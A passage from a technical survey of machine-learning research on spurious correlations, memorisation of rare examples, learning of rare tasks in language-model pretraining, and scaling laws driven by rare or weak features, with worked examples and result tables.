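According to the re-examination, retraining has no special advantage of its own, but the objection still holds. If a new last layer on features learned from unbalanced data does as well as full training on balanced data, the unbalanced data can't have damaged the features much. Hill and colleagues add that nobody has a substantial theoretical explanation of why standard training learns both kinds of feature.

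The ResNet-50 in these experiments had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many classes of birds. It may therefore have learned to detect birds before it saw Waterbirds, which could partly explain why the retraining succeeded. Izmailov and colleagues found in 2022 that the quality of the features depended strongly on the architecture and this earlier training. The successful retraining on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about a network that starts from random weights, which is the case that the proofs about cows cover.

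The 2020 experiment on Waterbirds by Sagawa and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed and trained only a simple classifier on randomly chosen combinations of its features. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations, but at least 42.4% with enough combinations to fit all the training images. The underlying features were the same in both cases, so the whole increase came from how the classifier used them.

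The two image datasets are therefore poor support for the claim that rare features go unlearned. They show that a network can fail on rare examples even when it has learned the feature it needs. They don't refute the claim either, because the core feature in both is common. A bird of an unusual species, with a shape that appears in hardly any training images, would be a closer match to the left-facing cow. If the earlier layers had never learned that shape, a new last layer could do little to help the network recognise the bird.

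### How the remedies compare

If the network has the right features, the cheapest remedy is to change how it weighs them. Most methods do this by giving the minority more influence. *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on each group by a number that makes up for its size, or draws images from all the groups equally often. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training, raising the weight of whichever groups currently have a high loss. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two in 2019, choosing the strength of weight decay and the stopping time separately for each method:

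| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.7% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| Upweighting | 88.0% | 95.1% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Both methods need weight decay or early stopping to work well. With ordinary settings and long training, group DRO reached only 76.9% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 41.1% in CelebA, where standard training scored the same. Once a network has memorised the minority images, their loss is close to zero, so multiplying it by a large number changes little. Hill and colleagues saw the same effect develop during training. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell dramatically with upweighting, but not when they discarded majority images instead.

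The figures for standard training are now out of date. In the 2026 experiments by Fazla and Hashemi, a network trained in the standard way, with the two classes balanced but not the groups, reached 81.2% on the worst group in Waterbirds. Their other results leave less room between the methods than the older table suggests:

| Training on Waterbirds | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All images, balanced classes | 81.2% | 98.0% |
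| All images, balanced groups | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| A random tenth of the images | 62.2% | 96.7% |
| A random tenth, with groups as balanced as possible | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| A tenth chosen by Fazla and Hashemi's method | 91.9% | 92.8% |

A random tenth of Waterbirds contains only a few waterbirds on land, while a balanced tenth can include all 56. Average accuracy hardly shows the difference between 81.2% and 62.2% in worst-group accuracy. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, found the same with even smaller random subsets, and warn that high average accuracy can hide such losses.

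Fazla and Hashemi's method doesn't need group labels for the images. It first trains a network with an emphasis on the images that are easiest for it, so that it learns mainly the background. A second network then learns what the first one doesn't capture. The method uses the two networks' losses during training to score how difficult each image's background and bird are, and chooses the images based on these scores.

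Choosing training images by a single difficulty score is less reliable. Training on the tenth of the images with the largest early errors gave 88.1% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. On UrbanCars, it gave 28.5%, compared with 51.1% for a random tenth. The spurious feature in UrbanCars is the city or country background behind a car, so an image can be difficult because its background is misleading or because the car is hard to recognise. Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that training on a subset with a weaker spurious correlation doesn't reliably improve accuracy on the worst group.

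Mixing images can directly break the link between label and background. In 2022, Yao and colleagues introduced LISA, which blends two images that have the same label but different spurious features, such as a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water. It also blends images with the same background and different labels. If the two backgrounds in a same-label pair contribute b and −b to the output of a linear model, a blend with mixing weight λ reduces the contribution to (2λ − 1)b, which is zero for an equal blend. The label is still 100% waterbird, so the network has to use the bird. Ordinary Mixup rarely makes such pairs, because two waterbirds drawn at random from the training set have different backgrounds only about 10% of the time. Yao and colleagues reported worst-group accuracies of about 89% on both Waterbirds and CelebA, which is close to group DRO. Like group DRO, LISA requires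 group labels.

Augmentation that ignores groups can lower accuracy on some of them. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported in 2022 that adding random crops to the training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet reduced its accuracy on one class, the barn spider, from 68% to 46%, although random crops are a standard way to raise average accuracy. A cropped image keeps its label even if the crop removes the detail that distinguishes one spider from another. The network then learns to give the same answer without that detail, and the classes that depend on it most lose the most accuracy.

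## Long-tailed data: when memorising single examples helps

In the patch model, memorising a photograph of a left-facing cow does not help with new photographs. But Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some memorisation is necessary for the highest possible accuracy when data has a *long tail*, meaning many kinds of example that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles, in foliage or against the sky, and most combinations turn up only a few times, if at all.

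Feldman measures how far a network has memorised the label of training example i by

mem(i) = Pr[right on i, trained with i] − Pr[right on i, trained without i]

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. This is broader than memorisation as defined earlier, which meant fitting an example through its noise. If the training set contains a single black cow and the network learns from it what black cows look like, that counts too.

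### Why examples seen once are worth fitting

In Feldman's example, photographs come in many kinds, and each kind has a label ("cow" or "no cow") that nobody could guess from the other kinds. Half of all photographs belong to 500 *atypical* kinds, each making up one photograph in 1,000. The other half belong to 500,000 *outlier* kinds, each making up one in a million. The training set contains 1,000 photographs.

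| | Atypical kinds | Outlier kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds that appear exactly once in training | about 184 | about 500 |
| Share of new photographs from those kinds | 18.4% | 0.05% |

A learner that memorises all 684 of these photographs gets new photographs of the same kinds right. Its total error is 34%, all from kinds that don't appear in the training set. A learner that guesses instead gets half of the new photographs of these 684 kinds wrong, which raises the total error to 43%. Almost the whole gain from memorising comes from the 184 atypical kinds, but the learner can't distinguish these from outliers when each kind has appeared only once, so it has to memorise the outliers too.

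Theorem 2.3 gives the general cost. Each wrong answer on a training example that appears once adds

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

to the expected error, where n is the number of training examples and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. This is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the example it is about 0.27/n. Feldman also works it out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds, with the kth most common kind 1/k as frequent as the most common. There τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples appear once. With ten equally common classes, not fitting those examples costs about 7 percentage points, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%.

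Memorising examples seen once improves accuracy mainly because some kinds have a frequency of around 1/n. If every kind were either well represented or an outlier, memorising these examples would improve accuracy by almost nothing. In the example, memorising the 500 outliers alone improves it by 0.025 percentage points.

A learner should still memorise a rare example if its label is probably right. With two classes and a 90% chance that the label is right, the expected loss of accuracy from not fitting the example is only a fifth smaller than if the label were certain. A wrong label on a common kind of photograph is different, because the learner can detect the mistake from the other examples.

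### What a new example shares with the memorised one

This calculation treats all photographs of a kind as identical. Real photographs differ, so Feldman adds an assumption, called *coupling*, that the network's answer for a training example carries over to new examples of the same kind. Feldman then multiplies the extra error from not memorising single examples by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the answer carries over. Feldman proves that this number is close to 1 for certain linear classifiers if examples of the same kind overlap a lot and examples of different kinds hardly overlap. In one case that meets these conditions, about half of each example's squared length comes from a part common to its kind.

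The patch model is at the other extreme. In the earlier example, each photograph has a feature of length one and two noise patches with a squared length of 45 each, so two left-facing cows share about 1/91 of their total squared length. The network fits the photographs through the noise, which makes up the other 90/91 and never recurs.

The 15 left-facing cows also count as memorised under Feldman's definition. If one of them were missing from the training set, the network would get it right only about half the time, but memorising them doesn't reduce the error on new cows. Under Feldman's theorem, failing to fit an example increases error, but not every way of fitting it necessarily reduces error. Both results can be right, and which one describes a real dataset depends on how much a new rare example has in common with the memorised one.

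### Leaving training images out

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on real images. Retraining a network without each image in turn would take millions of runs, so they trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. Each CIFAR-100 training image was therefore used to train about 2,800 networks and left out for about 1,200. The difference between these two groups' accuracy on that image estimates how much the networks memorised it. The difference between their accuracy on a test image estimates the training image's *influence* on that test image.

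On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones. The difference is small, as one would expect if many of them are outliers or mislabelled.

The theory more specifically predicts that single memorised images should matter a lot for single test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

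| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 888 (8.9%) | 1,462 (2.9%) |
| Test images paired with only one training image | 774 | 1,298 |

They then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, compared with 72.3% when training on a random 70% of the images. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images in those pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

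This is strong evidence that networks use memorised images to classify similar new ones, but it probably overstates how much those images help. Feldman and Zhang chose them for their influence on the same 10,000 test images they then used to measure the drop. On a fresh test set, other training images would matter instead. CIFAR-100 also contains many near-duplicates, and pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of these were images that looked alike but weren't from the same series.

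### Noise that differs between classes

Feldman's theory doesn't describe how a network trains. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) does, using a version of the patch model in which memorised noise can help. In *benign overfitting*, a network fits all its training data, including the noise, and still does well on new data. Earlier proofs of this kind showed benign overfitting only when the feature was strong enough compared with the noise.

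In the new model, each example has one patch with the feature u_k of its class k and one with the noise A_k ζ. The entries of ζ are independent random numbers with variance 1. The matrix A_k, which differs between classes, stretches ζ more in some directions than in others. For instance, the incidental details might be mostly fences and hedges in cow photographs, and mostly kerbs and shop fronts in car photographs.

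The noise is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so its average contains no information about the class. But two noise vectors from the same class can overlap more strongly, positively or negatively, than two from different classes. The network can use this difference because some of its ReLU filters respond to noise pointing one way and others to noise pointing the opposite way.

The *noise correlation ratio* compares the overlaps within class k with those between classes k and j:

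Γ = |S_k| · ‖A_kᵀA_k‖² / (|S_j| · ‖A_kᵀA_j‖²)

Here |S_k| is the number of training examples in class k, and ‖A_kᵀA_j‖² is the average squared inner product between a noise vector from class k and one from class j. If two classes of equal size each have noise spread evenly over a million directions, and they share 100,000 of those directions, Γ is 10. If they shared all million, Γ would be 1.

Theorem 1 shows that the network fits the training data in every case. What happens on new data depends on the feature and on Γ:

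- If the feature is strong enough, the network does well on all new examples of the class.
- If Γ is large, it does well on "long-tailed" examples, with an error of at most Σ_j exp(−cL²Γ) for some constant c.
- If the feature is weak and Γ is small, the error stays above a fixed level.

The second result is much narrower than it sounds. L measures how strongly an example's noise activates the filters of that example's class, so "long-tailed" refers to examples whose noise gets a strong response from the trained network, whether or not they are rare.

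If all classes grow equally, Γ stays the same, so more data doesn't improve this second guarantee. If only the other classes grow, Γ falls. Xu and Chen think this explains why Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding majority images helps the minority. But their theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, and it compares classes, while the majority and minority groups in that experiment cut across classes.

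Xu and Chen's experiment on artificial data had five classes with 100 examples each. When Γ was high, test accuracy was nearly perfect even when the feature was almost absent. But they raised Γ by enlarging the noise in a single direction. If each class had its own direction, at the highest setting, Γ = 1,400, that direction would make up about three quarters of the noise's squared length. A direction that strong in nearly every example of a class is really a common feature with a random sign. The experiment also used only 100 filters for its 500 examples, while the theorem requires more than ten times as many filters as examples.

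Xu and Chen also scored each real image by how much it adds to the overall size of its class's covariance matrix, which records how the pixels vary together. High-scoring images, such as scrawled digits, looked atypical. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing them lowered accuracy much more than removing low-scoring images did. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the network had memorised the removed images or that their noise was what helped.

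### Combining features seen once

A memorised example can also help with new examples that don't resemble it as a whole. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a linear model in which each example contains a few of many possible features, and its label is the sum of those features' weights.

Suppose the model has learned that two common features have weights of 2 and 5. A training example with both of them and one rare feature has a label of 11, so the rare feature must have a weight of 4. Another example shows in the same way that a second rare feature has a weight of 7. The model can then predict that the two rare features together contribute 11, although no training example contained both.

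This fails if the two rare features appear only once, in the same example. The data then determine only the sum of their weights, and gradient descent started from zero gives each a weight of 5.5. The proof therefore needs most examples to contain at most one rare feature. Zhou and colleagues guarantee this by making the frequency of the ith feature fall in proportion to i^(−α), with α above 1 if the labels are exact and above 2 if they contain random errors.

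With exact labels, the expected squared error on new examples is at most about

s · (ln²d / (ns))^(1 − 1/α)

where n is the number of examples, d the number of features and s the average number of features per example. The same bound holds for new combinations of almost all the features that appear in the training data. For α = 2, four times as much data halves it. With random errors of variance σ² in the labels, each feature seen only once adds about σ² to the squared error, ignoring logarithmic factors.

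They also tested neural networks on adding three handwritten digits. Nines were rare in training, and every test example contained at least one new image of a nine. Networks that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer did much worse, although it also fitted the training data.

In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, and gave each a value from 0 to 9. Each character appeared in exactly one training example, and each test example contained two of these characters.

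| How the network combines the three images | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Adds three separate outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| One layer on top of separate features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Two layers on top of separate features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the images from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that memorisation made the new combinations possible, because weight decay prevented memorisation and raised the test loss. The training loss with weight decay was still at most 0.05, but the ten rare characters occur in at most ten of roughly 32,000 training examples, so even large errors on them would hardly change this average. Strong weight decay also restricts everything else the network learns.

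The Omniglot test used the same ten images as the training set. It shows that a network can reuse a stored image in a new combination, but not that it can recognise the character in someone else's handwriting. To classify a rare kind of cow, a network must recognise it in new images. The test with nines used new images, but the network had been trained on more than one nine.

### Telling helpful memorisation from harmful

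The most direct test of whether memorising a rare example helps is to train networks with and without it, then compare their accuracy on that example and on new examples of the same kind. If accuracy changes on both, the network has learned something that recurs, whereas a change only on the original example means it has stored noise.

Testing whether memorising a rare example helps requires enough new examples of the same kind, which standard test sets often lack. Feldman and Zhang found 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images with a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and at most 1,015 of them strongly influenced a test image. The others may be useless, or the 10,000 test images may not include anything similar. Leaving out whole groups of similar images also helps, because if a network can learn the same thing from either of two photographs, removing just one makes both look unimportant.

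Another approach is to suppress memorisation throughout the network and see which examples it then performs worse on. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image an additional random label and trained an extra output layer to predict it. That layer can predict the random labels only if the network's features identify individual images. They then trained the rest of the network to make those predictions fail.

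On ImageNet, this raised the test accuracy of a vision transformer by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. Reshuffling the random labels every epoch removed the gain, so it came from suppressing memorisation. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer than half as many images per class, the same method lowered test accuracy. It didn't help on small subsets of ImageNet either, but it helped a lot when wrong labels were added. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, it left the network unable to classify the rarest classes correctly. Suppression was incomplete, because some of the memorisation moved to earlier layers.

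These results support Feldman's view that memorisation matters most where examples are scarce. However, *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) argues that memorisation is particularly harmful when the data contain a spurious correlation, because learning then stops too early, as described above for Waterbirds.

A network learns mislabelled and rare examples equally late, so telling them apart requires a separate check. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, trained a network on half of the data, then continued training on the other half only, and recorded when it forgot each example from the first half. It forgot mislabelled examples quickly, because the second half contained similar examples with the right label, but forgot rare ones slowly, because little in the second half resembled them.

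On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, ranking images by forgetting time put a mislabelled image ahead of a correctly labelled one in 94% of random pairs, compared with 74% for learning time. Removing the quickly forgotten images improved accuracy when there were wrong labels, whereas removing the images learned last reduced accuracy more than removing images at random. But the method can miss a wrong label on a rare example. If the only photograph of a black cow has the wrong label, nothing in the second half contradicts it, so the network will forget it as slowly as a correctly labelled rare example.

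## Rare tasks in language-model pretraining

The network in the cow example failed because it memorised the 15 left-facing cows and then had nothing more to learn from them. A language model in *pretraining*, its initial training on a large body of general text, mostly sees new text at every step, so a rare task keeps coming back in new forms. Memorising earlier examples doesn't remove the error on later ones. Small models still fail to learn rare tasks that larger ones learn. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that this is because tasks compete for room in the network, and in a small model the frequent ones fill it and overwrite what the model has just learned about a rare one.

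### A network with room for N features

Their toy model has up to 32 tasks. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers. A task's correct outputs depend on the input's components along certain directions, which are the task's features. All the features are perpendicular to one another. The network first reduces the input to N numbers, where N is the network's *width*. All the tasks share these numbers, and the network computes each task's outputs as weighted sums of them.

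Let λ be the average squared error that the network makes on a task because it lacks a feature. This error equals the square of the feature's strength in the outputs. If the task makes up a fraction π of the examples, missing the feature adds πλ to the average loss. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's *utility*, and their Theorem 3 shows that the loss is lowest when the network keeps the N features with the highest utility. Utility therefore determines whether the network keeps a feature, while in the patch model a similar product, the number of examples times the squared length, determined how fast the network learned it.

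Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the jth feature of each task has λ = 1/j². The common task's features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059, 0.038 and so on. The rare task's utilities start at 0.05 and 0.0125.

| Width | Common features kept | Rare features kept | Error left on common task | Error left on rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 13% | 100% |
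| 5 | 4 | 1 | 13% | 39% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 7% | 24% |

A network of width 4 trained only on the rare task would learn four of its features and do the task quite well. On the mixed data, it learns four of the common task's features instead, because replacing the fourth with the rare task's first would raise the average loss. When Huang and colleagues trained networks of six widths for a million steps, ten times longer than usual, the networks still didn't learn the tasks they had no room for.

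In the simplest test, each of the 32 tasks had one feature and all the features were equally strong, so only frequency mattered. A network of width N learned the N most frequent tasks, as far as the tested widths could show. In other runs, the rare tasks were also more complex, meaning their error was spread over more features. Frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still predicted the losses well.

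### How frequent tasks overwrite a rare one

The theorem describes the best solution but not how training reaches it, so Huang and colleagues also consider training in a network of width 1, on two tasks with one feature each. The network's only direction lies at an angle θ from the common feature towards the rare one. With learning rate η, a step on a common example reduces θ by η sin 2θ, and a step on a rare example increases it by the same amount.

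When θ is small, each common step therefore multiplies it by about 1 − 2η. With η = 0.01, 82% of the angle is left after 10 common steps, 13% after 100 and practically nothing after 1,000. If rare examples are 1,000 steps apart, the network starts almost from scratch at each one.

Proposition 6 extends this to wider networks. Suppose a network has learned only the frequent tasks, and a rare example turns the direction of its least useful feature by an angle θ towards the rare feature. The loss then changes by

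(μ_N − π_r λ_r) sin²θ

where μ_N is the utility of the least useful feature and π_r λ_r that of the rare one. If μ_N is larger, the loss rises and training turns the direction back. In the two-task example, this happens at width 4, where the utilities are 0.059 and 0.05. At width 5, the least useful common feature has a utility of only 0.038, so the rare feature replaces it.

Theorem 4 shows that the frequent tasks' total push on the shared part of the network is at most 2√(μ₁δ), where μ₁ is the highest utility among the frequent tasks' features and δ is the part of their loss that the network hasn't yet removed. In the example, if the network learns only common features, δ falls from 0.21 at width 4 to 0.023 at width 40, so the limit falls from 0.89 to 0.30. Huang and colleagues conclude that a large network can fit the frequent tasks so well that they hardly disturb anything else.

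The theorem gives only an upper limit. At the best solution for the frequent tasks, their push is exactly zero at any width, so the limit alone can't explain why small networks forget. Proposition 6 explains it better. A small network has no unused direction, so every step towards the rare feature removes something a frequent task needs, and that task's push returns.

As the network fits the frequent tasks, their gradient shrinks, but unlike in gradient starvation, this doesn't hinder learning of the rare tasks. Each example belongs to one task, so fitting the frequent tasks doesn't reduce the error on rare examples, and the gradient from those examples stays at full strength.

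### Injecting rare tasks into real text

To test this in a realistic setting, Huang and colleagues pretrained language models with the openly published OLMo design on up to 210 billion tokens from Dolma, a public text collection. The models had roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and differed mainly in width.

How often a natural task occurs in such text is hard to count, so the researchers inserted two artificial ones. They picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens precede a third that indicates whether the first value is smaller than the second. In "Address analyze pony", for example, "pony" stands for "true". In the addition task, the third token is the one whose value is the sum of the other two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task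 has 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on only half of them. A model can get the other half right only if it has learned something about the hidden values.

The frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, the lowest being one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, on both the training and held-out pairs. On the addition task, only the larger models at the higher frequencies showed *grokking*, in which accuracy on held-out examples rises long after the model has fitted the training examples.

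The effect of model size varied with frequency. Huang and colleagues plotted loss on the comparison task against loss on ordinary text, which shows how well a model does on the rare task at a given level of general ability. The table also lists the average number of times each training pair would appear in 50,000 batches.

| Frequency | Examples per batch | Appearances per training pair | Effect of model size |
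|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 1,000 | All sizes follow roughly the same curve |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 100 | All sizes follow roughly the same curve |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10 | Smaller models level off one by one at a higher loss |

At the two higher frequencies, larger models learn the task sooner only because they learn everything sooner. At the lowest frequency in the table, a small model falls behind a larger one on the rare task even when it matches the larger one on ordinary text. Larger models also reach a lower loss at this frequency for the same amount of computation. This is the paper's strongest evidence that model size does more than speed up learning.

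The models that learned the tasks had learned features that generalise. In a model that had clearly mastered the comparison task, the hidden order of the 100 tokens lay along a single direction in the first layer. When the researchers replaced one token's position along this direction with another's, the model's answer changed as expected 96% of the time. The order was easier to read out from larger models and from models that had seen the task more often.

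### Spacing the examples further apart

If small networks forget between rare examples, longer gaps should impair learning even when the total number of examples stays the same. In the toy model, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied the missing examples in one batch. At the longest gap, about 400 of the 512 examples in that batch came from the rare task. In narrow networks, the response to the rare features rose after each such batch and fell back almost to zero before the next. Wide networks kept enough of the response for the next batch to add to it. Longer gaps reduced how much networks of every width had learned by the end of training, but the reduction was much larger in narrow networks.

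They repeated the test with OLMo models by inserting N examples every N batches, with N between 1 and 100. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones left the model with a higher loss on the task.

Forgetting may not be the only cause. In the network of width 1, a rare step multiplies a small angle by 1 + 2η and a common step by 1 − 2η, and the product is the same in any order. So longer gaps do harm only if the network learns less from one large batch than from many small ones. That is likely in the toy experiments, because the optimiser was a version of Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size, and the researchers also capped the size of the gradient. A batch with 1,280 times the usual number of rare examples therefore can't move the weights 1,280 times as far. But wide networks trained the same way lost much less, and the researchers could see the decline between injections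 directly, so forgetting must be one of the causes.

### What the gradients show

Huang and colleagues also measured whether ordinary text disturbs the weights that a rare task needs. They inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. For the neurons in the first feed-forward layer that mattered most for the task, they calculated the gradient of the loss over all 10,000 pairs, which gives the best direction for learning the task. They then used cosine similarity to compare this gradient with the one from each training batch. Cosine similarity is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

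In the batches with inserted examples, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 for the 300-million-parameter model, while for the 20-million-parameter model it varied widely from batch to batch. The gradient from ordinary text alone had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 in the smallest model and almost exactly zero, ± 0.02, in the largest. Ordinary text therefore moved the smallest model's weights along the task's direction about as strongly as the task's own examples moved the largest model's.

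The average similarity of 0.10 is positive, which means that ordinary text pushed the weights in the direction that helps the task, so it isn't evidence of overwriting. The swings are more relevant, but some of the difference in their size follows from width alone, since random directions overlap less in a larger space. Layers in the largest of the three models are about 11 times as wide as in the smallest. If the measurement covered equally many neurons in both, chance overlaps should be about 3.3 times smaller in the largest model. The measured spread was 4.5 times smaller. This fits the idea that a larger model has more room, but it doesn't show that training had separated the tasks.

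Huang and colleagues present their explanation as one of several, because larger models can also represent more complicated functions and learn more from each example. They didn't test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained for unusually long, and extreme frequencies might give different results. They don't claim that size is the only remedy, and making a rare task more frequent in the data may be cheaper than training a larger model. They see their results as consistent with Feldman's argument that memorising rare examples can be useful, since a model that retains single examples for longer can combine them into a general rule.

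### Why the tail decides the total error

The loss of language models falls smoothly and predictably as they grow. An earlier fit to many training runs, which Huang and colleagues use, gives the loss as

L = L₀ + A/N^0.46 + B/D^0.51

where N is now the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and L₀, A and B constants. With unlimited data, the last term disappears but the middle one remains, and it is 1.9 times as large for a model a quarter of the size. If the formula holds that far, which isn't certain, there is something in the data that a smaller model never learns. The formula doesn't say what, or why the loss should follow a power of D at all.

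Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive such a power law from rare features. They rank the features from most to least frequent. The feature with rank r occurs in an example with probability r^(−ζ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it contributes Br^(−β) to the error until the network learns it. Both exponents are greater than 1. If a network learns a feature the first time it sees it, the expected error after D independent examples is

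U(D) = Σ_r Br^(−β) (1 − r^(−ζ)/Z)^D

In each term, the first factor is what the feature costs and the second is the probability that it hasn't appeared yet.

A feature has probably appeared once its expected number of occurrences, Dr^(−ζ)/Z, is above 1. The boundary between seen and unseen features is therefore at about rank

r_v = (D/Z)^(1/ζ)

Adding up the costs of all the features beyond this rank, with the sum replaced by an integral, gives

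B/(β − 1) · r_v^(1−β) = B/(β − 1) · (D/Z)^(−p), with p = (β − 1)/ζ.

The error thus falls as D^(−p). Some features beyond the boundary have appeared by chance, and some before it have not. Accounting for this multiplies the estimated error by Γ(1 + p), where Γ is the gamma function, but leaves the exponent unchanged.

A mistake on a feature matters only when the feature occurs, so it is natural to set β equal to ζ. If both are 2, then p = 1/2 and Z = 1.645:

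| Training examples | Boundary rank | Share of the original error left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 78 | 0.69% |
| 1,000,000 | 780 | 0.069% |

A hundred times as much data cuts the error to a tenth. After 10,000 examples, about 84% of the remaining error comes from features beyond rank 78, although these make up less than 1% of all feature occurrences.

The error falls much more slowly when the tail is heavier. With both exponents at 1.1, which is closer to the distribution of words, p is 0.09, and halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data. If there are finitely many features, the power law eventually ends and the error falls faster.

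The least realistic assumption is that one occurrence is enough to learn a feature. In the cow example, a feature had to occur in about 45 photographs to grow as fast as the noise. If every feature needs m occurrences, the boundary moves to (D/(mZ))^(1/ζ) and the error is about m^p times as large. For m = 45 and p = 1/2, the error is about 6.7 times as large, but it still falls at the same rate. Rare features can therefore produce a power law even when a network needs many examples of each, as long as it needs the same number for every feature.

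### Features that are weak instead of rare

Other theories predict the same kind of curve without rare features. In *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026), every example contains every feature, but the features differ in strength. The input consists of d random numbers, and the target output is a sum of terms plus random error. Each term depends on the input's component along one direction, and the kth term's weight is proportional to k^(−γ).

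A feature can be found only when its effect stands out from the noise. Defilippis and colleagues prove that, if γ is above 1/2, finding the kth feature takes a number of examples proportional to d·k^(2γ). Below this threshold, no method can find it. For γ = 1, the second feature needs four times as many examples as the first, and the tenth needs a hundred times as many.

With n examples, the error from the features not yet found falls as (n/d)^(−1+1/(2γ)), which is (n/d)^(−1/2) for γ = 1. After the last feature is found, the error falls as 1/n. In simulations with ten features and γ = 1, the switch to the 1/n rate came at about 100 examples per input dimension, as predicted.

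*Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer to the problem. Each feature is a polynomial of degree q in the input, so finding it requires about d^q·k^(2γ) examples. The exponent of the error stays the same. A simpler method that doesn't look for intermediate features needs more than d^(2q) examples. For d = 400 and q = 2, ignoring constants, that is 26 billion examples, compared with the 160,000 needed to find the strongest features. But the proof is for a procedure that learns one layer at a time, not for ordinary gradient descent, and it covers γ above 1/2 only when the last step from features to output is linear.

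These exponents agree with the formula of Zhao and Ren. A weak feature with weight k^(−γ) contributes about k^(−2γ) to the squared error and requires a number of examples proportional to k^(2γ). Setting both β and ζ to 2γ gives (β − 1)/ζ = 1 − 1/(2γ), the same exponent. We therefore can't tell from a smooth loss curve whether a network is missing features because they are rare or because they are weak.

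The theories do differ on model size. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) study a network that learns from the noisy outputs of another network, whose features again decline in strength. They call the number of features that can be learned from a given dataset its *effective width*. When they trained networks with Adam on a fixed dataset, those with widths close to the effective width did best, and wider ones did worse because they fitted noise. The theory behind this is heuristic, but its predictions match simulations.

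In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, larger networks did better on the rare tasks. The main difference is probably the data. Nguyen and Barbier reused the same noisy examples for 10,000 epochs, so extra width gave the network more ways to memorise noise. Huang and colleagues trained their toy networks on new examples at every step, and the target outputs contained no errors. Pretraining is closer to the second case as long as the text is mostly new, so a larger network is more likely to help.

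### When a model learns individual tokens

All these theories imply that a smooth loss curve hides many separate steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for such steps in more than 110 pretraining runs. The models had between 290 million and 6 billion parameters, and the longest run used 300 billion tokens. They tracked the loss on individual tokens in held-out text, such as one word in a particular passage.

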